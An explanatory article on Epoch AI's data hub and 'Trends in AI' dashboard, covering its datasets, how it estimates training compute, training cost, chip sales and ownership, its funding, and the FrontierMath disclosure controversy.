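# Epoch AI's Data Hub and Trends Dashboard: How the Figures on AI Compute, Cost and Hardware Are Made and Used

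## What the data hub and the trends dashboard contain

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on artificial intelligence (AI) and publishes it for free. Its data hub contains datasets on AI models, chips, data centers and companies, which can be browsed online or downloaded. Its dashboard, "Trends in AI", summarizes part of that data as a few growth rates and totals. An entry in a dataset is typically an estimate for one thing, such as the computation used to train one model. A growth rate on the dashboard is less directly based on the evidence, because Epoch's researchers calculate it by fitting a trend to many entries.

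According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the work began in 2021, when a group of volunteers gathered details of hundreds of machine learning models. In 2022 they published "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning", a paper on how the computation used to train leading models had grown over the decades, and its success led them to found Epoch AI. The institute launched the dashboard in April 2023 as "Key Trends and Figures in Machine Learning", explaining that readers had previously had to search several papers for the numbers. The first version covered training compute, model size, training data, hardware efficiency, algorithmic improvement and investment.

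The data hub opened in June 2024 with two datasets, which Epoch AI described as over 800 historically significant models and over 180 models with very large training runs. A hardware database came next. In April 2025 the paper *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) brought a dataset of large computing clusters, and datasets on AI companies and data centers followed later that year. Most of the 2026 additions concern chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the reasoning: AI's trajectory depends on how much computing capacity exists, who owns it and who uses it. ("Data explorer" is Epoch's name for a dataset together with its interactive charts, table and download.)

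### The units

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both, so it helps to check which one a writer means.

A chip that sustained 10^15 FLOP/s for a day would perform about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. At that speed, a training run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 1,160 chip-days. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 5.8 million chip-days at the same speed, or 58 days on 100,000 chips. Real runs take longer because they reach only part of a chip's peak speed.

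Epoch measures large stocks of hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits) by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

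This comparison uses specifications on paper, and Epoch calls it an imperfect proxy. Memory and communication between chips also matter, especially for inference (running finished models). Epoch built a separate index for inference in November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year on that index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. H100e can therefore mislead someone who wants to know how many users a fleet of chips can serve.

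### The datasets

The models dataset is the oldest and the one people are most likely to need. Epoch AI applies three overlapping labels in it:

- A notable model meets at least one of several criteria: a state-of-the-art result, over 1,000 citations, over a million monthly users, a development cost above a million dollars, or historical significance.
- A frontier model was among the top ten by training compute when it came out.
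- A large-scale model took at least 10^23 FLOP to train.

The threshold for "frontier" rises as models grow, but the threshold for "large-scale" is fixed at 10^23 FLOP, so the number of large-scale models rises partly because that much compute has become cheaper. Each record also has a confidence label that indicates its error range, from a factor of 3 either way ("Confident") to a factor of 30 ("Speculative").

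The chip datasets are easier to mix up. *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips the big designers have delivered, including those not yet switched on. *AI Chip Owners* divides those chips among the companies that own them, and *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much capacity five American developers have available to use. For example, Epoch's median estimate is that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e in December 2025 (90% interval: 1.25 to 2.19 million), but OpenAI owned very little of it, so *AI Chip Owners* counts that capacity under Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies. *AI Chip Components* covers the wafers, packaging and memory that go into the chips.

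Epoch AI's *Data centers* dataset covers physical sites and has replaced *GPU clusters*, which Epoch now marks as deprecated. *Machine learning hardware* contains chip specifications, and *AI companies* contains business figures. The table shows the main datasets as they stood in late 2026.

| Dataset | What it counts | Size or coverage | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Training compute, parameters, data, hardware | Over 3,500 models since 1950 | Papers, press releases, news, Epoch's estimates |
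| Machine learning hardware | Chip specifications and release prices | Over 180 accelerators | Manufacturers' datasheets |
| GPU clusters (deprecated) | Performance, cost and power of clusters | Over 500 clusters, 10–20% of world capacity in March 2025 | News, press releases, supercomputer lists |
| AI data centers | Power, compute and cost by site | 96 sites, 15.1 GW of IT power | Satellite images, permits |
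| AI chip sales | Chips delivered, with compute, cost and power | Five designers, from 2022 at the earliest | Earnings reports, analysts, media |
| AI chip owners | Who holds the chips | Large cloud companies, xAI, Chinese buyers as a group, others | Chip sales data, vendor disclosures, analysts |
| AI chip users | Compute that AI developers rent or use | Five US developers | Power disclosures, filings, analysts |
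| AI chip components | Wafers, packaging and memory consumed | Four designers, 2024–2025 | Chip sales data, bills of materials |
| AI chip imports | National shares of AI compute | Since 2022 | Customs and domestic production data |
| AI companies | Revenue, funding, staff, compute spending, users | Firms near the frontier, no formal criteria | Company statements, media |
| Benchmarks | Models' test scores | Over 40 evaluations | Developers, third parties, Epoch's own tests |

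The hub also has smaller collections, which Epoch AI describes in a line each. They include data on AI use at work, software vulnerabilities and the ChatGPT histories of 5,000 American panelists.

### The dashboard's headline figures

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* had six figures at the top after its November 5, 2026 update. Three are growth rates, which readers can view as a yearly factor, a doubling time or orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) per year.

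| Headline | Value | Doubling time | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities | 14 index points a year | n/a | n/a |
| New compute sold each quarter | 2.5× a year since 2024 | 9 months | 0.40 |
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× a year since 2020 | 5.2 months | 0.7 |
| Build time, gigawatt-scale data center | 2.1 years | n/a | n/a |
| Largest known AI data center | 1.5 million H100e | n/a | n/a |
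| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× a year since 2023 | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

The three forms of a growth rate contain the same information. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then

OOM per year = log₁₀(g)

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) / log₁₀(g)

For g = 5, log₁₀(5) is 0.699 and log₁₀(2) is 0.301, so the doubling time is 12 × 0.301 / 0.699, or 5.2 months. Dividing 3.6 by the OOM figure is a quick way to calculate this by hand.

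Epoch gives the 5× yearly growth rate for training compute a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Over five years, 4× a year multiplies training compute by about 1,000, 5× by about 3,100 and 6× by about 7,800. Because small differences in the yearly rate compound so quickly, projections of the trend should include the interval.

The "new compute" figure is the most likely to mislead because it measures the computing power of chips sold in each quarter, not the total in existence. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. This is consistent with the growth rate of new compute because the period since 2022 includes 2023, when quarterly additions were growing roughly 6× a year.

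The figure for chip performance per dollar is an average over a period of uneven growth. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The dashboard lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest data center, at 1.5 million H100e, but Epoch's data centers page lists the same site at 1.112 million. Epoch may have updated the two pages at different times. The ranking also depends on the measure used, since the data centers page ranks an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first by power, with 1,037 MW compared with 946 MW for Colossus 2.

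The first headline uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from scores on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale, so that a model gets a higher score for doing well on harder tests. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another, so the index can compare an old model with a new one even if no single test suits both.

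The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 (at its medium setting) 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Because the zero point is arbitrary, this score does not make it 16% more capable than GPT-5, and the ECI trend has no doubling time. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that feature.

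### Choosing, downloading and citing

The choice of dataset depends on what the claim is about:

- For one model or a trend across models, use AI models, and state which label (notable, frontier or large-scale) defines the sample.
- For what a laboratory can train or run, use AI chip users. The owners dataset answers a different question.
- For where the chips are, use AI chip imports for countries and AI data centers for sites. The second covers only a minority of world capacity, so adding up its sites does not give a national total.
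- For work on clusters before 2025, GPU clusters is still usable, with the caveat that Epoch has removed the names of Chinese systems and rounded their values to one significant figure.

You can download most datasets as CSV files, which open in any spreadsheet program, and several also as ZIP archives. The GPU clusters dataset has a raw file and a processed file. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) recommends the processed one, which leaves out low-certainty rumors and possible duplicates.

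Epoch publishes the data under a Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY 4.0), which lets anyone use, share and adapt it, including commercially, as long as they credit the source and note any changes. Epoch's example citation for GPU clusters gives the publisher (Epoch AI), the title ("Data on GPU Clusters"), the documentation page's URL and the access date. The citation for chip sales also names individual authors, so it is best to follow the format in each dataset's documentation.

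The access date matters more when citing Epoch's data than in most citations, because Epoch revises old entries as well as adding new ones. Careful users keep a copy of the file they downloaded, since the live version may no longer match their published number a few months later.

### Who pays for it

Epoch has been an independent nonprofit with its own board since early 2025. That year it raised $10.3 million, spent $5 million and had 21 full-time staff, according to its annual impact report (Epoch AI, 2026). Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, totaling $47.8 million, or about 96% of the donations for which the page gives an amount. The latest grant, in October 2026, was for $22.7 million.

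Epoch also takes paid work, including from companies whose models and hardware it tracks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all commissioned benchmarks, evaluations or reports, and Google DeepMind paid for the paper behind the ECI. Other clients include the UK government, the EU AI Office, the electricity research institute EPRI, and investors such as Bridgewater and Sequoia. Epoch says it does not lobby or recommend policies, and that when it chooses partners it looks for full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which gives it a modest financial interest in the industry's growth.

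FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned, damaged trust in Epoch most. Epoch told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked, and OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the benchmark. When this came out around the start of 2025, critics questioned whether OpenAI's scores on it meant much. Epoch's lead mathematician said the institute had not yet independently verified OpenAI's results, according to Eulerpool's *Transparency in AI Research*. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, conceded that the partial disclosure was a mistake and that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence" in its results. He promised that for future benchmarks Epoch would keep ownership, offer AI companies equitable access and name the funders before release. The episode is a good reason to be cautious about OpenAI's FrontierMath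 scores. It gives less reason to doubt the compute figures, because Epoch publishes the model records with notes on how it reached each estimate, so outsiders can rework them as they can't with a private set of problems.

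## Estimating a model's training compute, data and cost

An entry in the AI models dataset starts when Epoch's staff find a model and decide whether it belongs there. The original Transformer, whose design most language models since have built on, is a convenient example. Google researchers described it in the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need", which contains nearly everything needed for an estimate.

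### Finding the model and deciding whether it counts

Epoch AI runs a weekly automated web search for new models, and staff add others by hand from papers, press releases and news. Major models usually enter the database within two weeks. According to Epoch AI's documentation, less prominent ones can take months.

A model qualifies for the database if reliable documents show that it exists and matters to machine learning, if it learns, and if somebody trained it. The last condition excludes Marvin Minsky's early thesis on neural-analog reinforcement systems, which is purely theoretical, but the database does include SNARC, the learning machine he built.

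The Transformer also counts as notable on citations alone. The citation rule is harder to apply to less famous papers, because Epoch's explorer page sets the threshold at 1,000 citations and its documentation sets it at 5,000. Epoch's 2022 and 2024 studies of compute trends both used 1,000. For counting notable models, it is therefore better to use the label in the downloaded file, and give the file's date, than to rebuild the category from the written criteria.

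The cost threshold for a notable model is $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is higher. Grok 4 cost an estimated $500 million, so the threshold is now about $5 million. Staff can also mark a model as notable at their discretion, for instance if it is unusually cheap for what it does.

The database's coverage is uneven. In June 2026, about half of its entries (1,801) were language models developed since 2018, and only 215 dated from before 2010. When a model comes in several sizes, Epoch generally records the one that used the most compute.

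### Three ways to estimate training compute

If the developer has published the training compute, Epoch AI enters that number. The total includes the compute used to train any existing model that the new one builds on. Epoch records later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) in a separate column. It does not adjust for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one.

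Where the developer has published nothing, Epoch prefers to count the operations. Running a network once on a token (a word or piece of a word) takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters on every token, this gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

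A token counts once for each time the model trains on it. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, only the active parameters count.

When the architecture or the amount of data is unknown, the hardware may still be known:

training compute = chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, is the weak point in these estimates. Large runs typically reach 30–50%, but developers often don't report the figure. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) often assumed 10%, and sometimes guessed the chip from a model's year of publication.

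ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows the hardware method at work. OpenAI reported about 2,500 V100-days, meaning days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip. It did not report the number format, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's peak is 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and a utilization of 0.3:

2,500 days × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 × 86,400 s/day = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

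At a utilization of 0.5 the answer would be 1.35 × 10^22, or 1.7 times as much.

For the Transformer, Epoch counted operations layer by layer:

- The model has six encoder-decoder pairs. Each contains three attention sublayers, at 2.6 × 10^6 FLOP per token, and two fully connected sublayers, at 1.7 × 10^7. The six pairs together take about 2.5 × 10^8.
- The output layer adds 6.1 × 10^7, for a total of 3.1 × 10^8.
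- Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 × 10^9 tokens.
- Multiplying by three to include the adjustment of the parameters gives 3 × 3.1 × 10^8 × 7.5 × 10^9 = 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP.

For the 213 million parameters that the paper reports, the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is 38% higher. The gap seems to come from embedding tables, which turn each token into a list of numbers by looking up a row, and this takes no arithmetic. Epoch counts two of these tables, with about 61 million parameters in total. Without them, the shortcut gives 6.8 × 10^18.

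But that close agreement is partly a coincidence. Epoch's worked example gives each attention head (a component that relates tokens to one another) an input of 64 numbers, but each head in the Transformer reads all 1,024 of the token's numbers. Correcting this raises the layer-by-layer count to about 9.3 × 10^18. The real model also uses the same table for its embeddings and its output layer, so practically all its parameters do take part in the arithmetic. The shortcut's 9.6 × 10^18 is therefore the better estimate, and Epoch's worked figure is about a quarter too low.

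The third method estimates compute from benchmark scores, and Epoch uses it when details of the architecture, data and hardware are all scarce. For each benchmark, researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose compute they know, then read off the compute that matches the score of the model they are estimating. They combine many benchmarks, and can limit the comparison to models that use compute about as efficiently as that model. For leading language models from 2024, they used the Llama 3 family as the standard.

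Studies of how scores depend on compute have to leave out these estimates, because each one already assumes the relationship being measured. Including them would make compute look like a better predictor of scores than it is. Researchers can remove them using the "Training compute estimation method" column in the data.

### What the confidence labels mean

The labels represent 90% intervals, with estimates accurate to within a factor of 3 for Confident, 10 for Likely and about 31 for Speculative. Epoch AI adopted this definition in June 2024, so the labels in older downloads may mean something else. Each record has one label for its compute, parameters and dataset size, based on the least certain of the three. A model labeled Speculative may therefore have a good compute estimate but a poor data estimate.

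A record stays Confident if utilization is the only input that has to be guessed, because the plausible range is narrow. The record for MedBERT, a medical language model, could fall to Likely because its developers trained it for a week on one V100 but did not report the arithmetic precision, which could change the estimate by a factor of four.

Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-4's training compute "Speculative". OpenAI did not publish the figure, so Epoch AI worked from secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. The estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the label corresponds to a range of about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which also includes the estimates for GPT-3.5 and Grok 4. A single Speculative record therefore can't support a claim about how much more compute one model used than another. A trend across many records is more reliable because independent errors partly cancel,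 but errors common to all the records, such as a wrong assumption about hardware utilization, do not.

Developers rarely disclose figures that could test an earlier estimate. Anthropic came close in December 2026, though the estimate came from an independent analyst, Vladimir Nesov, and not from Epoch. Nesov had guessed that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, relays Anthropic's statement that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and in many cases considerably less. Nesov replied that the statement covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, probably including several Opus 4 versions, and now suspected a different number format and less training data than the guess had assumed. If that limit applies to the Opus 4 models, the guess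 was at least three times too high, which is outside the Confident range but possibly inside Likely. The comparison is loose because Anthropic did not give figures for individual models.

### Training cost

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated cost in two main ways. Their preferred method charges a training run for the value that its hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. They assume that hardware loses value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, in line with the historical improvement in chips' price-performance:

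value at start = purchase cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

hardware cost of the run ≈ value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Suppose a chip costs $20,000, including its share of servers and networking, and is worth about $14,500 when training starts a year after it became available. Using it for 100 days costs about $1,280, so a run on 25,000 such chips costs $32 million before electricity. Buying the chips would have cost $500 million. Published figures for the same model can therefore differ widely, depending on whether they count the use of the hardware or its purchase. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate $40 million for the training run and $800 million to acquire the hardware.

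The other method multiplies chip-hours by the rental price on a public cloud. It is simpler, but its results are about twice as high on average, because large developers own their chips or negotiate private rates. Both methods give similar growth rates for training costs since 2016, at 2.4× a year (90% interval: 2.0× to 2.9×) based on hardware and energy and 2.5× a year based on cloud prices.

Neither estimate covers the whole cost of developing a model. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, the researchers added the cost of staff and experiments. Staff costs, including equity, made up 29–49% of the total, while energy made up only 2–6%. Including experiments raised the estimate of GPT-4's hardware cost from about $40 million to $90 million. These broader estimates still leave out the cost of acquiring data and most of the cost of building data centers.

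Epoch's published growth rate for training cost has changed over time. In June 2024 Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, an earlier version of the dashboard, gave 2–3× a year, roughly the interval around 2.4×. A figure of 2.5× is within that range, so it doesn't indicate acceleration. The November 2026 dashboard gives 3.5×, which is a real difference, most likely because it covers different models and years. The older rate covers all frontier models since 2016, including many that Google trained on its own chips, whose cost is hard to estimate. Without those models, the 2024 rate was already 3.0×. The current dashboard concentrates on language models since 2020. If their compute grows 5× a year and a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year, their cost grows about 3.5× a year.

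Epoch AI's cost table lists GPT-3 at $2 million in May 2020 and Grok 4 at $500 million in July 2025. Those two records imply growth of about 2.9× a year, which is between the old and new figures. The table still includes the 2.4× trend, so anyone quoting a growth rate for cost should also give the period and the models.

These figures also differ from a company's total spending on compute, which includes research and serving customers. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

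### Training data

Datasets have grown more slowly than compute. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) repeats the 2025 Stanford AI Index's figure that datasets for language models double every eight months, or grow about 2.8× a year.

In the best-known projection from this trend, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public text written by people, and that language models would be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. It could happen sooner if developers heavily "overtrain" their models, which means training a smaller model on more data than is optimal for its size so that it is cheaper to run.

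The compute shortcut gives a rough check. Epoch lists Llama 3.1-405B, a dense model from July 2024, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that figure by 6 × 405 billion parameters gives about 15.6 trillion training tokens. Doubling every eight months, the token count would reach 300 trillion after 4.3 doublings, or 34 months, around spring 2027.

The projected period has therefore begun, but there is little public evidence on whether any developer has reached the limit, because leading developers rarely publish dataset sizes. None of the dashboard's six current headline figures concerns data. The projection is best cited as a 2024 estimate that has not yet been confirmed or refuted. It covers only text that people wrote and made public. Developers can reuse text or train on text that models generate, so running out of new public text would not necessarily stop datasets from growing.

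### How fast training compute grows

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published the first widely cited growth rate for training compute, a doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, based on about 15 models. Epoch AI analyzed over 120 models in 2022 and found that the doubling time was closer to 6 months, down from about 20 months before deep learning took off around 2010. Training compute for the very large models that companies began to build around 2015 seemed to follow a separate, slower trend, doubling every 10 months.

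In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates and several ways of choosing the models. The table compares those results with the older ones and the current dashboard's figures.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sample | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Epoch's 2022 sample | From about 2010 | 4× | 6 months |
| Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
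| Frontier models | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Frontier models, with them | 2018–May 2024 | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |
| Frontier language models, current dashboard | Since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

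The 9.5× rate for language models is high because they were small in 2017 and caught up with the largest models of any kind around 2020. Their growth then slowed to about 5×. Extending the 9.5× rate into the future would assume that the faster growth from catching up continues.

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from 2017, were far above the trend in training compute. They used most of their compute to simulate games. Including these two records makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterward. Epoch left them out of its preferred estimate but said it was not confident in its reading of the slowdown.

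Growth of 5× a year fits language models since 2020 well. The largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold in just over five years, from 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 to 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. That is 4.2× a year, toward the low end of Epoch's interval of 4× to 6×.

### What happens when developers stop reporting

There is much less evidence for the trend after Grok 4's release in July 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing 5× a year, it would have reached about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either somebody trained a model of that size without disclosing it, or growth slowed.

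Anthropic's statement is partial evidence that training compute is growing more slowly. Its limit of 10^26 FLOP is a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, and Nesov notes that it covers models which "pushed the frontier of capabilities". But the statement covers most of the year's Claude models, not all, and Nesov suspects that the largest ones used more. For now, the 5× rate describes growth from 2020 to 2025, so using it to estimate the training compute of a 2026 model assumes that the trend has continued.

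Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that half of the notable models have no compute estimate, and that most of these are frontier models. Almost none of the past year's leading models has an estimate. This also makes the "frontier" label less reliable, since a model can't enter the top ten by compute if nobody outside the company can estimate how much it used.

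In December 2026, Our World in Data, a publisher of research and data on global problems, argued in *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) that companies should have to publish the figures. The article attributes AI progress to more compute and better methods. Compute depends on chip factories, power plants and grid connections, which take years to build. Better methods face no such limits. If they account for most of the recent gains, capabilities could keep rising quickly even where construction stalls, and governments would have less time to react. Outsiders can't separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute without knowing how much compute was used. The companies already have the numbers, so publishing them would require no new reporting system.

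Developers' main reason for secrecy is competition. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an example from a related subject. METR, which evaluates AI systems and developers, was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". The redactions were not specifically about training compute. A total in FLOP would presumably reveal less than details of method, but together with a model's performance it would give rivals some idea of how efficient a company's methods are.

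A reader of Ritchie's article objected that companies count FLOP in different ways and that an operation on an old chip is not worth the same as one on a new chip. A reporting rule could deal with much of this by specifying what to count and requiring companies to report the number format. The remaining ambiguity would probably be small compared with the factor-of-30 uncertainty in a Speculative estimate.

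Anthropic has begun to publish some related information. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company allocates its compute. Kaplan (2026) released the company's pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, after OpenAI had published its own. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. Loss curves therefore track the results of training and don't replace a figure for the compute used. The 10^26 limit is more useful to Epoch, and it suggests that a company can disclose at least a range without revealing the exact size of each model.

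## Estimating chips, their prices and data center capacity

Estimating training compute from hardware requires the chip's peak speed, which Epoch takes from its *Machine learning hardware* dataset. Epoch also uses these speeds to convert chip sales and data center power into H100 equivalents (H100e), so an error in one chip's entry can affect several other datasets.

### The hardware catalogue

Epoch AI includes a chip in its dataset if someone has trained a notable model on it or if major cloud companies rent it out for machine learning. The dataset records speed, memory, power use and price on release. The prices often come from news reports or price archives instead of datasheets, and many cells are empty.

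Each chip has several peak speeds because it can handle numbers in different formats. FP32 uses 32 binary digits per number, FP16 uses 16 and INT8 uses eight. Shorter formats are less precise, but Epoch AI notes that halving the length usually doubles the peak speed.

The choice of number format affects the trend as well as the level. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites growth in chip speed of 1.28× a year at FP32 and 1.38× at FP16, which compound to 12-fold and 25-fold improvements over ten years. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses FP32 to keep comparisons consistent across chips. This suits a long history, but it understates what recent chips offer for AI, because developers have largely moved to 16-bit and 8-bit formats. For a single training run, the best figure to use is the chip's speed in the format the developer used.

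Misreading a chip's quoted speed or the number of chips can double an estimate. Nvidia usually quotes speeds "with sparsity", a feature that skips some calculations involving zeros and doesn't help with most work. The H100's datasheet gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second on this basis, so Epoch AI uses half that figure. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, but industry sources that mention "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s rather than 100,000.

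### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia rarely says how many chips it has sold, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI therefore calculates:

chips sold = hardware revenue × the chip's share of revenue ÷ average price

Nvidia's revenue from computing products was $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023 and $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Epoch subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among chip types using Nvidia's remarks to investors. For example, Nvidia said Blackwell chips made up nearly 70% of computing revenue in the quarter ending in April 2025.

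Prices are harder to find because large buyers negotiate them privately. Epoch uses press reports and analysts' estimates to set a price range for each chip, such as $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2025. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. Epoch uses the median result as its estimate and the middle 90% of results as the interval.

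The row for Nvidia A100s in the second quarter of 2022, from a January 2026 version of the data, shows what comes out:

- The estimate is 226,324 chips, with a 90% interval of 173,378 to 293,623.
- At $12,000 each, they cost $2.7 billion.
- An A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second and an H100 performs 1,979 trillion. The chips therefore count as 226,324 × 624 ÷ 1,979 = 71,362 H100e.
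- At 400 watts each, they would draw about 91 MW.

Epoch leaves the figures unrounded to make them add up, so the last few digits are not meaningful. Most of the uncertainty in the chip count comes from the price per chip, which Epoch varies between $10,000 and $15,000. Spending of $2.7 billion buys 272,000 chips at the lower price and 181,000 at the higher one. The spending figure is therefore more certain than the chip count, but it can't serve as an independent check because Epoch derived the count from Nvidia's revenue.

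The cost and power figures cover only the chips. Servers, networking and buildings cost extra, and a data center typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips. This explains why two of Epoch AI's totals differ. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives over 10 GW for all the chips it tracked, before overheads. A later Epoch AI estimate, which multiplies the chips' power by 2.5, gives about 30 GW for all chips sold through 2025.

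Outsiders have had one good opportunity to test the method, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed the company's shipments outside China up to October 2025. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 generation) and 6 million Blackwells, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so the Blackwell total was 3 million chips. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its combined total was within about 2% of Nvidia's, but its Blackwell figure was 15% too low. The Hopper result is the weaker test because Epoch had based its price range partly on Huang's disclosure.

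AMD's AI chip sales are harder to estimate because the company reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors together. It has said AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024, but Epoch has to estimate their share for most quarters. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch assumed that AI chips made up 25–40% of the combined $3.24 billion, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion, before accounting for uncertainty about prices.

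### Google, Amazon and the Chinese designers

Google designs its TPU chips and buys them from Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. Epoch estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had about $20 billion in AI revenue in 2025. Roughly 65% of that came from custom chips, and Google bought most of them, for around $12 billion.

Since these chips have no market price, Epoch adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then allows for Broadcom's profit margin:

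price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

With a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500. Epoch's median price estimate for the TPUv7 is $12,000, but one research firm estimated $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would have bought 50% more chips.

For Huawei, Epoch mostly combines other analysts' estimates. Its best estimate for 2025 is about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips and 600,000 of the more powerful 910C. The US Commerce Department put the total at only 200,000 Ascend chips, though it may have counted only those made entirely within China's supply chain. In a note in the data, Epoch calls its intervals for Huawei "relatively unprincipled" and warns users not to take them too literally.

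Epoch AI has better evidence for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer that it added as a sixth company. Cambricon's annual report lists 117,436 chips sold in 2025. Epoch subtracts about 7,200 small chips for other devices, which leaves around 110,000 AI accelerators.

Epoch's estimates were furthest off for Amazon. Epoch now relies on Amazon's February 2026 statement that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch based its earlier estimate on data centers, so Amazon's case is also the best test of how well the two methods agree.

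### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by dividing its sales estimates among buyers. Nvidia has repeatedly said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch uses analysts' estimates to help split that revenue among them. For 2025, Epoch estimated that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta for 13%, Amazon and Google for 9% each, and Oracle for 7–8%.

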